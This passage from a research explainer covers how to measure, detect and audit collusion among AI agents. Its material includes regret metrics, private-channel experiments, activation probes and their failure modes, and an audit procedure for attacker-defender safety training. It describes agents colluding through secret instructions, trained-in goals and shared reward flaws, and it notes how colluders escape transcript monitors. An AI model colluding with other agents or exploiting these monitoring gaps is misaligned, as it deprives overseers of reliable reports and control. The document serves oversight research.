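Nakamura and colleagues also measure who benefits. An agent's regret is what it could have gained by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the members. Here A and B could not have gained by switching, while C could have earned 3 on documentation instead of 2, so the coalition advantage is 1. The measure doesn't count what a coalition takes before the others choose. If C had ignored the false claim and taken the documentation, the advantage would have been zero, even though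 A and B would each still have earned 2 points more than under the best plan.

Team regret has the opposite weakness. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favor themselves without reducing the team's score. When the coalition included the agent that controls shared supplies, its members usually came out ahead, but the team's regret stayed at its normal level, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because team regret can miss this kind of collusion, an audit needs both measures.

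### Does a private channel cause collusion?

The main experiment gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, which Nakamura and colleagues count as collusion in action. But chance alone would produce a rise in about half the models if the channel had no effect. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect a general effect on actions.

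The messages did change when the private channel was present, and a judge model that scored conversations for collusion from 0 to 5 rated them 0.51 points higher on average (interval 0.35 to 0.71). Some of these messages sound like ordinary teamwork, such as a suggestion to avoid duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. The judge's rankings agreed reasonably well with people's on the simplest question, whether collusion occurred, but less well on questions about manipulating others.

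Nakamura and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1-mini with 50 seeds instead of ten and found a gain of 2.18 in coalition advantage, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose that model because its earlier result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

### When nobody knows the best result

In these small tasks, a computer can find the best joint choice by trying every combination or by using the task's known structure. For messier problems, Nakamura and colleagues replace the optimum with the outcome of a normal run under the same rules. A collusive team can then have zero regret if the agents in the normal run are incompetent or have fallen into the same bad arrangement. Regret can also come from honest mistakes, so an auditor has to compare matched runs that differ only in the suspected cause.

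Attacker-defender training has no agreed team score. Nobody knows the best possible set of attacks, and a stronger attacker makes a good defender look worse. A practical substitute is to score the defender on a fixed mixture of harmful and harmless prompts and compare its score with that of a separately trained defender of the same size. The difference would measure how far this run fell short of the other, so it would understate the shortfall from the best possible result.

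### Reading the models' activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes can find colluding agents. In its core tasks, four agents form a committee that votes between two options. In the collusive runs, some members receive a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push the worse option.

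The probe learns a direction in the activations that separates colluders from honest members. Each agent's score is its position along that direction, and a rule then combines the agents' scores into one score for the group. For example, if the four agents score 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the Peak Suspicion rule takes the highest score, 2.1. The Deception Split rule, which assumes two colluders, subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, giving 1.9.

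Rose and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All four models they tested reached 1.00 on the committee tasks. The best method for each model also reached 0.99 or more on a blackjack task in which agents passed signals through ordinary table talk.

The results were weaker on tasks such as code review and news writing, which differ more from the committee votes. The best method caught only 38 percent of collusive runs with Llama 3.1 70B, at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1 percent of honest runs. The probes also transferred poorly to the peer-verification game, where nobody instructs the agents to collude. The best of five methods reached an AUROC of 0.728, and three did no better than chance.

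### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In the committee runs, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note that they had declined it. A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell these decliners from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A re-implementation of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the decliners.

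Mohsin and Rahman then trained two better probes. The first was trained on agents instructed to collude and a wide range of innocent agents, including some that had declined to collude. The second was trained on agents that all received the same prompt and chose freely whether to join the scheme, so the probe could not identify colluders by detecting the instruction. The table gives AUROC except in the last row.

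| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against decliners | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The probe trained on instructed colluders lost most of its apparent success when the instruction was removed. Removing it also gives both probes unfamiliar text, which alone could lower their scores. But the probe trained on free choices kept more of its accuracy, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision. At a practical threshold, that probe still misses more than half of collusion attempts, and training it on more examples did not help.

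Mohsin and Rahman also control for the evidence available to a monitor. They score every attempt, including failed ones, before the committee votes, because the outcome reveals the answer. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but catches nothing before it. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote, so a probe that beats a transcript reader may have access to evidence that the transcript lacks.

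### A collusive goal in the weights

If an attacker and defender learned to collude through training, there would be no written instruction to detect. In the test closest to this case, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model's weights. They trained one adapter on replies from agents that had colluded, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on replies from honest agents that had coordinated. They then gave every agent the same honest instructions in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the collusive adapter voted for the target 96.1 percent of the time, while agents with the honest adapter never did.

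Both probes still ranked the agents well. The one trained on instructed colluders separated the two adapters with an AUROC of 0.995, and the one trained on free choices reached 0.928. Results were similar on public messages sent before any coalition member had publicly argued for the target (0.991 and 0.891).

The alarm thresholds were less reliable. The probe trained on instructed colluders flagged every run with the collusive adapter, but also flagged 21 percent of runs with the honest one. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14 percent of the collusive runs. Mohsin and Rahman point out that either probe might also be detecting traces of the training replies' style.

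This result is encouraging for cases where a model acquired a goal through training. But the adapters copied agents that had once received instructions, so it doesn't show that a probe can detect collusion that two roles learned from rewards alone. An attacker in safety training is also instructed to deceive the defender, so a probe could fire on every attacker, whether or not it was colluding. The honest examples would have to include attackers with the same instructions.

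### Auditing a run in which both scores rise

Suppose that in the invented run with two judges, the attacker's average reward rose from 0.05 to 0.10 and the defender's from 0.99 to 1.13. The table shows the starting mixture of outcomes and two final mixtures that would each produce the final averages, as percentages of rounds.

| Outcome | Start | Real improvement | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
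| Unfaithful attack, safe response | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Disguised attack, safe response | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful response that both judges catch | 30 | 10 | 13 |
| Harmful response that only the harm judge catches | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Attacker's average reward | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Defender's average reward | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The rewards are identical, but the model on the right gives harmful responses twice as often. An auditor could separate the explanations in this order:

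1. Confirm that both averages come from the same rounds, then split them into their terms. The harm and safety rewards add up to 1 whenever the judges agree. Here they average 1.00 in the case of real improvement and 1.07 in the other, which exposes the 7 percent of rounds that paid both roles. If the length bonus is what rose for both, the likely cause is collusion on plain requests.

2. Have people, or a judge that took no part in training, label a mixed sample of early and late exchanges. Among faithful attacks, the true rate of harm falls from 60 percent to 10 percent if the improvement is real, and to 25 percent if the judges disagree. If it doesn't fall at all, the defender's higher reward comes from judge error. This is the same kind of gap as the one between the solver's agreement reward and its accuracy in the proposer-solver runs. The auditor should look closely at exchanges that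 paid both roles. Harmful responses there mean that the two are colluding through a flaw in the safety judge. Harmless ones mean that the attacker has learned to trigger false alarms in the harm judge.

3. Test both roles with outside partners. If the attacker has become worse at breaking the original model than its own earlier versions were, it has stopped trying, and collusion is the leading explanation. If it breaks other models easily but not its partner, and the partner also resists outside attacks, both roles have improved. A defender that resists only its partner has specialized.

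4. Train a new attacker against the frozen defender, rewarding it only for harm that the independent judge confirms. Train another against the original model with the same amount of computing. Similar success against both would mean that the defender has gained little real protection. Much lower success against the trained defender supports real improvement.

5. Measure what the defender has lost. The defender in *CHASE* (2026) refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, yet its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. A loss like this isn't evidence of collusion, but higher rewards can hide it. The harmless prompts should include some that resemble attacks.

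6. If the roles can react to earlier rounds, force one of them to depart from its usual behavior and see how the other responds, as economists did with pricing algorithms. In the multi-turn training that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the attacker adapts to the defender's earlier responses, so this test would apply. A hostile reaction alone wouldn't prove punishment.

7. Use probes, if at all, to choose which transcripts to read. With current error rates, an alarm isn't proof of collusion, and silence doesn't rule it out.

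8. Repair the suspected payoff or judge and repeat the training with several seeds. If the exchanges that paid both roles disappear and the defender becomes safer against outside attacks, the original reward was probably the cause. If the exchanges persist, the auditor should look for another shared benefit or a weakness in the training itself, such as too little exploration.
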